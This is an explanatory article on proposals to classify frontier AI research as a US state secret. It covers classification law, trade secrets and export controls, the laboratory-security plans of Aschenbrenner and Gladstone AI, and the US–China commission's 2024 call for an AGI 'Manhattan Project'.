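# Proposals to classify frontier AI research as a national secret

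## What classification is and which parts of AI research it could cover

A government classifies information by formally marking it as secret. Once an official has marked a document, only people with a clearance and a need for its contents may read it, and anyone who passes it on risks punishment. Some writers, researchers and advisers, most of them in the United States, argue that governments should classify part of frontier AI research, as they do the design of nuclear weapons. Frontier AI research is the work that produces the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies do most of this research and mostly choose what to publish.

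If the methods behind frontier AI became state secrets, officials with clearances and some laboratory staff could still tell how fast it was advancing. Independent researchers, journalists and the public would have to rely on whatever information stayed open. How much stayed open would depend on what the government kept secret and which legal tool it used.

### How the US system works

US presidents run the classification system almost entirely by executive order, as Lauren Harper writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026). The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress put in its own category, Restricted Data, based on a doctrine lawyers call "born secret". Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for nearly everything else. Its text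 appears on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page.

Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions are all met. The official must have the authority to classify. The President, the Vice President, and agency heads and other officials designated by the President have this authority, as do people to whom they delegate it in writing. The government must own or control the information, have produced it, or have had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories, one of which is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The level of classification depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

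A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read a secret. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", meaning an official has decided that they need that specific information for government work. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance for satellites is not entitled to see a secret about submarines.

Few officials make the initial decisions to classify information. Most classification decisions are derivative, meaning that someone summarizes or reworks classified material and must carry its marking forward. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The ratio would probably be no lower in AI research, because researchers reuse each other's methods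 all the time. One decision to classify a training technique would apply to every code file, memo and slide that described it.

For AI companies, the condition about ownership and control matters most. When employees invent a method with the company's own money and outside any government contract, the government ordinarily neither owns nor controls it, so officials cannot classify it under the order, however important it is. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and from using classification to restrain competition. By contrast, a government contractor's employee who produces information that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

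No single law makes every disclosure of classified information a crime, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) explains. A federal employee who knowingly takes classified material to an unauthorized place faces up to five years in prison. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, unlawfully gathering or passing on national defense information carries up to ten years, and passing it to a foreign government's agent can bring life in prison or, in some circumstances, the death penalty. Many leakers instead face losing their security clearance, and with it their job.

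Some of these laws bind only people with authorized access, but many bind everyone. The Espionage Act can cover information that no official has marked as classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). As of 2017, prosecutors had used such laws almost exclusively against foreign agents and people with authorized access, and had never prosecuted a traditional news organization for publishing a leaked secret.

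### Trade secrets, export controls and nondisclosure agreements

AI companies already keep a great deal from the public, mostly as trade secrets. Unlike with classified information, the owner decides what to keep secret and can publish it at any time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), information qualifies as a trade secret if the owner takes "reasonable measures" to protect it and it has economic value because others do not know it. The law prohibits stealing a trade secret or knowingly receiving a stolen one, but competitors may use the same method if they work it out independently. Theft carries up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government, and the owner can also sue for damages.

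The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing the company's AI trade secrets, illustrates the difference between trade secrets and state secrets. To prove theft, prosecutors had to show that the files were Google's, but not that they were state secrets. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted Ding of economic espionage. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence of deliberate collusion with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the remaining conviction. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network.

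The government can impose export controls on technology it does not own. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) describes the Commerce Department as the main authority for most commercial technology, with the State, Defense, Energy and Treasury departments also playing a role. The controls apply to anyone who would send a controlled technology abroad, and they can also keep foreign students and researchers out of particular projects in the United States. Two American citizens in the same laboratory can still discuss the technology freely. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the criminal penalty for a willful violation at up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

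A nondisclosure agreement is a contract, so the parties decide what it covers. It binds only the people who sign it, and breaking it usually leads to a lawsuit or dismissal rather than prison. Companies use these agreements to protect trade secrets, and the government requires them for access to classified material. The government's agreements can also restrict unclassified writing. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a former CIA employee's book because he had not submitted it for review, although the agency accepted that it contained no classified information. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department won a judgment of about $5.2 million against Edward Snowden on similar grounds in 2020. An AI researcher who took a clearance might therefore have to submit a later essay on the pace of AI progress for government review, even if it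 contained no classified information.

### What a government could hide

"Classifying AI" can refer to classifying at least five things: algorithmic insights, model weights, the details of training runs, evaluation results, and the fact that a model exists. A government could classify any of these while leaving others open.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. Examples include the transformer, the network design that underlies modern language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Some insights need tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, says there is no strong link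 between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

Effective compute is a way of putting a number on what such insights are worth. It is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it:

effective compute = computing power × algorithmic efficiency

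A company can double its effective compute by doubling its computing power or by finding a method that needs half as much calculation for the same result. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. That is one and a half halvings a year, a gain of about 2.8 times (2^1.5), which they round to three. They estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. At these rates, someone who could count the chips but knew nothing about the methods would infer a 25-fold increase over two years (5 × 5), when the real figure was 225-fold (15 × 15). The efficiency estimate stops in 2023, so these are not figures for 2026, but they show roughly how large the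 gains missed by counting chips can be.

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a finished model. A company can keep the files that contain them on a few guarded servers. A thief who copies the weights has a working model immediately. Using a stolen research insight still takes chips, data and engineers, but the thief can apply it to every later model. The two can't be fully separated, because someone who has the weights can sometimes work out part of the method.

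The details of a training run include how many chips the developer used, for how long, on what data and at what cost. Even when developers publish some of these details, they are easy to misread. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Both figures could be right because they measure different things, but a reader needs DeepSeek's note about what it excluded to see that.

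Evaluation results record what a model can do in tests, including whether it can do something dangerous. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, already directs agencies to build a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities.

A government could also hide the existence of a model. Executive Order 13526 already lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when that fact is itself classified. If officials treated a model the same way, outside observers would not know to ask about it.

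A method, by contrast, can be hidden without hiding what the model can do. Suppose a company discovers a much more efficient way to train, an official lawfully classifies the technique, and the company goes on selling access to its models. A university group tests the models on 200 hard mathematics problems, and finds that last year's model solves 80 and the new one solves 150. The group has measured a large advance without learning anything about the technique. But it cannot tell whether the gain came from a better method, more chips or better data, so it has little basis for guessing whether next year's model will improve as much.

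Outsiders can also detect some methods, a property Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "observability". A subtle training trick may leave no trace that an outsider could find, while competitors quickly noticed the idea of models that reason at length before answering. All of this depends on outsiders being able to use the model. If the company kept the model for internal work, or a government took it over, the mathematics test would be impossible.

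### Why some people want secrecy

Proponents of classification want to keep a lead over a rival state, usually China, and to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to people who would misuse them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that a US government AI project would have to do both, although they think such a project would be unacceptably dangerous.

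The argument about rivals follows from effective compute. A country that cannot get enough advanced chips can partly compensate with better methods, and stealing those methods is quicker than inventing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. This example supports the claim that methods can substitute for chips, but it is weaker support for secrecy because the researchers attribute DeepSeek's result at least partly to algorithmic innovation, and American secrecy cannot stop Chinese researchers from developing methods themselves.

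A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told a congressional subcommittee that the government has a critical interest in protecting AI companies' trade secrets. The researcher said the government has an equally critical interest in understanding what those companies are building, and argued that it could pursue both at once. It probably could, with enough cleared officials inside the laboratories, but this would not help anyone without a clearance understand what the companies are building.

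The argument about misuse concerns terrorists and other small groups more than states. Such groups cannot afford to train a frontier model, but they may not need to, because techniques that improve a model after its main training are often cheap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a small team could use these techniques to strengthen a model that anyone can download. They take no position on which insights should stay secret. The case for secrecy is weaker for a technique that improves medical reasoning than for one that helps people build weapons. Many insights make AI more capable in general, so keeping them secret to prevent misuse also withholds their benefits.

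These aims call for different kinds of secrecy. A secret kept from a rival state has to withstand some of the best intelligence services in the world, but perhaps not for long, because some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before others find them or something better replaces them. Small groups have weaker spies, but a secret kept from them has to hold for as long as the capability remains dangerous. Sytsma, also at RAND, argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently, and that in the long run it matters more to control whatever turns a model into actual harm. Under Executive Order 13526, a document is classified for ten years by default if the official cannot name an earlier date. That seems far too long for most training tricks and possibly too short for a recipe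 that helps someone make a weapon.

Too much secrecy could also make rivals more dangerous to each other. Barnett and Scher describe a possible standoff in which countries hold back from racing because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. This standoff would need security tight enough to keep models away from terrorists but loose enough for governments to see their rivals' progress.

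## Two plans to lock down AI laboratories, 2024 and 2025

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, that the US government would soon have to take charge of the most advanced AI research and guard it like a weapons program. OpenAI had recently fired him over an alleged leak, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. In April 2025 the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study of what it would take to secure a government-run AI program. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who wants such a program, they argue neither for nor against it, as Perrigo noted in the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

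Both plans rest on the argument that as long as Chinese spies can steal whatever American laboratories discover, American research speeds up China's AI as well.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work, could arrive within years. Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power and the efficiency of methods were each growing about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold. On that trend he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". AI systems would then take over AI research and might fit ten years of progress in methods into one. The result would be superintelligence, AI far smarter than any person.
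2. Superintelligence would be militarily decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essays, he compares a lead of one to three years with the advantage of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons he puts 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost tens of thousands.
3. Methods matter as much as model weights, and need protection sooner. The weights of an AGI do not exist until someone trains it, but laboratories are already working out how to do that. He thinks that well-guarded methods could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he guesses that US export controls on chips raise Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold.
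4. Private laboratories cannot stop a determined state. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness* he writes that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. A security expert whom he does not name thought that China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI after a private crash program, if that were its top priority.
5. The laboratories must therefore tighten security at once, and the government must eventually run the research.

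He wrote that within a few years the secrets of AGI would clearly deserve treatment "on par with B-21 bomber or Columbia-class submarine blueprints". The government can classify those designs because it paid for them, but it can't classify the methods that AI companies develop themselves on the same legal basis. A government project of the kind he describes would solve this problem, because the companies would work as defense contractors.

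The security measures come in two stages. Laboratories could start by copying secretive trading firms, and by vetting and closely monitoring the few dozen people who need the details of each breakthrough. Later, all researchers would have security clearances, work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence, live under constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave their jobs. The data centers would be disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and no one could run code without approval from several people.

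In a later chapter, *The Project*, he describes how Congress would provide trillions of dollars, the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He expects the government's relationship with the laboratories to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, and does not think the government would have to own them. He also argues that no chief executive should have sole command of a technology this powerful, and that elected governments have long experience controlling armed force. Companies could pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

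*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* challenges the premise about military power, arguing that AI running in data centers may be more like electricity, which has to be combined with many other things to make a weapon. If so, AGI would still matter a great deal to armies, but protecting it like a weapon blueprint would be a poor approach because most of its uses would be civilian.

### His dates and what had happened by December 2026

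| Date he gave | What he expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Key AGI methods leak to China | No public evidence settles it |
| 2026–27 | Washington debates an AGI "Manhattan Project" | The debate came early: a congressional commission recommended one in November 2024 |
| 2027 | AGI is plausible | Still open |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The government project is under way | Not started, but the period runs to 2028 |
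| 2028–29 | AI rapidly improves AI | Still open |
| 2030 | Superintelligence | Still open |

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the technical forecasts had come true, gained support or were on track, unlike most of the political ones. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and the government had loosened export controls. In December the leading laboratories were still separate companies selling competing models.

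The government has taken smaller steps. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. According to Fagioli's *Trump Launches Genesis Mission, a Manhattan Project-Level AI Push*, the mission combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and data into one platform for research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, with classification controls. It applies AI to science but does not take over the companies' own research. The White House order of June 2026 on classified testing of cyber capabilities also falls well short of a government project.

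An early critic at Lawfare objected that if AGI were a decade away, there would be time for safety research and diplomacy, and no need for desperate measures. This objection is weaker now that many of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up. But accurate forecasts of how fast AI improves do not confirm his conclusion about who should control it. He also has a financial stake in his forecasts, and Fortune (2025) put the size of his AI-focused hedge fund at $1.5 billion.

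The whole argument depends on the forecast of a leak, which the public cannot currently test because successful spies leave little public evidence. *How did Leopold do* (2026) used an AI model to check the forecasts. In a discussion of it, one commenter pointed out that China was not known to have mounted a state cyberattack to steal weights or methods, and another doubted that evidence of one would have come out by then.

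### What the Harris brothers reported

Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers, data center executives, and researchers and executives at leading AI laboratories. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data center with former special forces operators to see how an attacker would approach it. They concluded that some cheap attacks could disable such a site for months, that many essential parts came from China, and that the laboratories' defenses would not stop a capable state.

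They claim that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, and they advise assuming that China already knows all of the laboratories' secret methods. They also say that some insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

The brothers write that Chinese intelligence pressures researchers through relatives and property in China, and that its targets include some US citizens of Chinese descent. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading laboratories were born abroad, and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. This shows how many people China might try to pressure, but it is not evidence that any of them has spied. The brothers also tell of Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked when a power cut made them miss a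 compulsory check-in. The brothers heard this story from an unnamed former official, who heard it from counterintelligence staff, who heard it from a dormitory assistant.

Some of the evidence is public, including the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, which both plans cite. According to the indictment, he copied files into a notes application and turned them into PDFs. The case is good evidence that one employee can steal a company's files, but weaker evidence that China directs such theft, because the judge acquitted him of economic espionage.

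Outside experts agree with the brothers that the defenses are weak. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already reached Nvidia's intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable.

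The claim that China has already penetrated every laboratory is much harder to check. The brothers attribute it to a former defense official with counterintelligence experience but do not say what the official based it on. The account of two serious security flaws at OpenAI comes from an unnamed former researcher there. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims "appear outdated". Many passages of the published text are redacted, although the authors say an unredacted version circulated in the White House. The secrecy may be justified, since details could help attackers, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

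Repetition can make this evidence look stronger than it is. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) relies on the Gladstone study and calls the laboratories the security equivalent of Swiss cheese. The investor Marc Andreessen had used the same phrase, and Aschenbrenner quoted him. Andreessen described Chinese penetration of the laboratories as "my own assumption".

### What they recommended

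The brothers want new data centers built far from cities, because preliminary work by several teams suggests that existing ones cannot be upgraded to withstand attacks by a state. They also want the parts to come from the United States or its allies. This could take years, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that some of the equipment required for RAND's highest security level for model weights does not exist yet.

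Staff would face detailed questions about family and travel, continuous monitoring, and inspection of their personal phones and laptops. The brothers think the ordinary Top Secret clearance process is too slow and misses useful information, so they suggest that private firms do the checks under an executive order. They would also expand an existing program that lets national laboratories hire foreigners, because the project would need foreign talent.

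They favor the Department of Energy as owner because it has experience with supercomputers and with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the officials and specialists they asked did not think the government could run the work day to day, so the department would supervise a partnership with the companies. Investors would share the profits from any model that was safe to sell, and the government would pay for security and oversight.

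The brothers model the project's chain of command on the one used for nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve each major decision, and minor ones could be delegated within narrow limits. An official with technical expertise would track the risk of losing control of the AI and report directly to the project's leaders. Researchers would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. The brothers add that the project would be much more than a secure research laboratory, because it would need to work with intelligence agencies on operations to slow China down.

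### Would a lead in methods last?

Aschenbrenner expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead once they stopped publishing. In April 2026 Mahmood told a House committee that China was generally considered to be about seven months behind, and blamed much of its success on a state-backed campaign to take American technology. A commenter on *How did Leopold do* put the best downloadable Chinese models three to six months behind, while a participant in *How far behind are open models* found a gap of about ten months on one reasoning test.

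These figures are a problem for both plans. If China already has all the secret methods, as the Harris brothers advise assuming, something else, probably chips, must be keeping the United States ahead. If the methods have stayed secret, then secrecy and a large advantage in chips have together given the United States a lead of less than a year.

Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* supports the view that chips matter most. OpenAI planned to run an automated AI researcher on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes other ways for laboratories with few chips to keep up. They use their chips more efficiently, hire experienced people, and train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation. Classifying training methods would do little to stop distillation, because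 a rival needs only the answers, which anyone who can use the product can collect.

Researchers also carry methods with them when they move. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degree in China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Contracts do not stop researchers from taking general know-how to their next job. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that, except in extremely narrow and dangerous areas, restrictions on information would probably not work for very long and would have too many drawbacks.

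Aschenbrenner's best argument that AI labs could keep their methods secret is that some trading firms stay ahead with strategies an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But a trading firm can profit from a small, brief advantage, whereas a country trying to keep its lead would have to protect its methods from the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. The RAND study of algorithmic insights gives reasons to doubt that many methods could be protected that well.

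Outsiders may not be far behind insiders. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* guesses that access to one company's private information is about as useful as seeing semi-public information, including rumors, 2.5 months early. Company staff gave the author similar answers. The guess is about understanding AI, and reproducing a method takes more than understanding it, but it does not suggest that companies are hiding years of progress.

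### How much speed would secrecy cost?

The usual objection to strict security is that it slows research. Aschenbrenner answers that a 10% slowdown is worth accepting, because keeping a lead at 90% speed is better than losing all of it to theft. He uses 10% as an illustration and doesn't estimate how much the full set of measures would slow research, though it includes secure rooms, isolated networks and several approvals before code runs. His comparison also assumes that the measures would stop all theft and that spies would otherwise take everything.

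A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes it possible to look at the cases in between. A country that is behind moves forward in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

Here δ is the share of the gap that leaked or shared methods close each month. In this example, with invented numbers, the leader advances 10 points a month, the follower advances 6 through its own research, and leaks close 5% of the gap. Over several years the gap settles at 80 points, where leaks add 4 points a month to the follower's progress and the two countries advance equally fast. If secrecy halves the leaks without slowing the leader, the gap grows to 160 points. If it also slows the leader by 10%, the gap is 120 points. If it slows the leader by 20%, the gap is 80 points, the same as without the added secrecy.

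Unlike the full model, the example leaves out how AI speeds up AI research. It still shows that a 10% slowdown could be worth accepting and a 20% slowdown might not be. Neither plan estimates which slowdown is more likely. The Harris brothers admit that their measures would probably slow the work, and they want the government to help fund tools that make secure research less burdensome. Losing foreign staff who cannot get a clearance could slow the work more than any procedure. Barnett and Scher, who think governments may need to restrict publication of high-risk methods, list the cost of protecting those methods as an open research question.

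### Would a secured project be safer?

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would give the United States time to be cautious. If it were two years ahead, it could stop for six months to make sure it could control its systems, but it would not risk doing so with a lead of only two months. Competing companies might not stop at all because each would fear the others, while a single project could choose to. This would be a serious argument for secrecy if secrecy did produce a long lead.

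The project's leaders would still have to use the time that way, and Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would be competent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a project without enough caution and security could do more damage to national security. The Harris brothers expect its data center to attract sabotage and perhaps military attack.

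A government AGI project could also provoke the race it was meant to win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* that superintelligence would upset the balance of power. But they oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI because it could lead to conflict between the great powers, according to Fortune's *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (2025). *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that even describing AI as a national security contest makes such a contest more likely. The Harris brothers reply that private companies pursuing superintelligence would provoke China just as much.

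Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can spot a mistake. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds that openness in computer security grew despite companies' long-standing warnings that it would harm innovation, and that it does not seem to have crippled the industry. That experience is a good reason to let outsiders examine safety tests, but a weaker reason to publish training methods, which a rival could use to build a stronger model.

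### What the public would learn

In his chapters on security and the government project, Aschenbrenner does not say what the public would be told. He notes in a footnote that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, writes that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here", and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials, which would inform some politicians. In another footnote, he expects freely available models to continue, a couple of years behind the best. He estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so outside observers testing a two-year-old model would be testing one with about a hundredth of the effective compute at the frontier.

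The Harris brothers say more about oversight and want the project to answer to elected representatives. They urge the United States to commit publicly to being as transparent as it can, partly to win over allies. But their oversight recommendations don't include regular public reports, published test results, or an outside body that could tell citizens how far the work had come. They also want to restrict information about major decisions. They see a remote site as useful partly because local records and freedom-of-information requests would be less likely to reveal sensitive details.

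The brothers accept that the project itself could not stay secret. Everyone they asked agreed that rivals would detect it from its energy use, so the public would probably hear of it too. It would be much harder to find out how capable its AI had become. The brothers call Silicon Valley gossip a surprisingly reliable guide to what is coming next in AI, and say they were hearing about companies' unpublished training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. Their plan would cut off that source for outsiders as well as for spies.

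Arnold, who has written books on the harm of excessive government secrecy, tries to keep some openness by sorting models by risk. Developers of low-risk models would have to disclose only enough for civil society to monitor them. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be transparent and run safety evaluations, while the state kept the models' weights and new methods secret. High-risk models and the methods for building them would be state secrets, so the public would know least about the most capable models.

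## The US–China commission's Manhattan Project recommendation of 2024

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The request came between the publications of Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers, who wrote as private analysts. The USCC is an official body that Congress created in 2000 to report each year on how economic ties with China affect American security. It holds hearings, takes classified briefings and makes recommendations, which Congress is free to ignore. It cannot fund a program, classify AI research or give orders to a company.

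The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* contains 32 recommendations, and the AGI program comes first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. All 12 members voted for the report. The vote covered the whole document, including sections on customs rules, biotechnology and Taiwan, so it doesn't show how strongly each member felt about AGI.

### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It did not say whether the government would own the resulting system or buy access to a company's.

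The recommendation also left its goal unclear. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the contradiction in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. A system that only equaled people would meet the first part of the definition but not the second. Officials would have the same trouble deciding which research to classify, because they would need to know what counted as AGI research.

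The first specific measure was to fund AI, cloud and data center companies and authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He later put the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, according to The Washington Times (2025), far less than the trillions Aschenbrenner's project would cost. Another commissioner, Randall Schriver, expected the private sector to lead the technical work.

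The second measure was a "DX rating", the highest priority the Pentagon can give an order. The Department of Defense (2022) uses two ratings, DO and DX. When necessary to meet a delivery date, a supplier must fill DO orders before ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders before both. Only the Secretary of Defense can approve a DX rating. Suppliers must also pass the rating on to their own suppliers. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, gives the example of a company building a warning system under a rated order, which must use the same rating when it buys semiconductors for that system.

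Suppose a chip maker can deliver 10,000 AI chips this month. It has a DX order for 6,000, a DO order for 3,000 and an unrated order from a cloud company for 8,000, all due at the same time. The DX and DO customers get everything they ordered, and the cloud company gets the remaining 1,000 chips. The commission wanted the DX rating to apply to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase that could cover a great deal. The rating would help each order less as more orders carried it, and university researchers would wait behind all of those orders.

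A DX rating does not make a program secret. An older Department of Defense list of DX programs includes national reconnaissance, much of which is secret, but also presidential helicopters and mine-protected vehicles.

### Did it ask for secrecy?

The recommendation does not mention classification, clearances or limits on publication. The commission described its two measures as "among the specific actions" it wanted, so it did not rule out others, but nothing in the recommendation shows that the members wanted AI research classified.

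The commission did worry about technology reaching China. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that covers AI, proposed a ban on giving investors based in China board seats or information rights in strategic technology companies. The ban would limit whom a company could tell about its work without making the work a state secret. The commission also noted that OpenAI could cut off users in China in July 2024, but that a developer cannot do this with an open model, which anyone can download. The chapter's recommendations still include no restriction on releasing open models.

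Readers who inferred secrecy did so mainly from the name "Manhattan Project". The Washington Times (2024) described the original project as the "secret World War II-era crash project" to build the atomic bomb. Tong's Reuters article, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, described it as a large collaboration between government and the private sector and did not mention secrecy.

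Kuiken's explanation is closer to the Reuters version. He told Axios that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had both relied on contracts with industry. But the Manhattan Project worked in secret, while Apollo put astronauts on the moon on live television. Lovely cited an observer on X who found it telling that the commission had not called for an "Apollo Project". The name is weak evidence of what the members intended, but if they wanted only money and speed, Apollo would have been a clearer model.

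The contracts could still have led to secrecy without a new law, because the government can classify research it pays for. The executive branch could have run the program almost as openly as Apollo or as secretly as a bomber project. If Congress wanted the public to see results, it would have had to write that into the law.

### The evidence that China was racing

Commissioner Jacob Helberg defended the proposal, telling Tong that "China is racing towards AGI". He argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US government.

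Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI and found AGI mentioned only where the commission recommended that the United States race to build it. He asked why the report did not include solid evidence, if the commission had any, but he did not claim that China was not racing. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

The evidence in the USCC chapter shows that China's government badly wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 plan aimed for world leadership by 2030. State-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion by one estimate, and officials planned to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, 119 were directly related to AI, and more than half of those were for autonomous vehicles or for intelligence and surveillance.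 A government that wanted economic growth and a stronger military, but had no particular plan for AGI, would be expected to do the same things.

According to the same chapter, China was behind on most of what AGI would need. One estimate put its chip makers about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Industry insiders interviewed in early 2024 thought its generative AI was at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said two years, although some analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by June. These figures don't refute Helberg, since a country can be behind and still be racing, but they suggest the race was less close than the recommendation implied.

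Some of Lovely's evidence is also weak. He argued that the 2017 plan's target for the size of the AI industry suggested ordinary industrial growth, but the plan was written five years before ChatGPT and is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. His article also reprints a comment in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern relayed the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions from meetings in China. Hsu had found no interest in an AI arms race there, only confidence that China could catch up cheaply later. This account is secondhand, and officials running a secret program would have been unlikely to describe it to a visitor.

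Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commission referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It seems that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text, but the mistakes have no bearing on what China was doing. Lovely's comparison with the "missile gap" is more useful. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of such a gap with the Soviet Union and used it to justify a large buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

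The commission may have had better evidence of a Chinese AGI program than it published. It told Congress in its letter that it puts some of what it learns from briefings into a classified annex. If the evidence was there, the public was being asked to support a race without being able to examine the reason for it.

Kuiken's defense needs less evidence. He said at a hearing that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". If he is right, even a small chance of a Chinese program could justify a large American one. After DeepSeek surprised many Americans with its models in January 2025, he said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain". He argued that Washington should not wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead.

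DeepSeek showed that Chinese developers were closer than many Americans had thought, but not that the Chinese state was running a crash program. The assumption that China is hiding its best work is almost impossible to disprove, because poor public results can always be explained as concealment. If the United States classified its own research, Chinese planners could make the same assumption about American laboratories.

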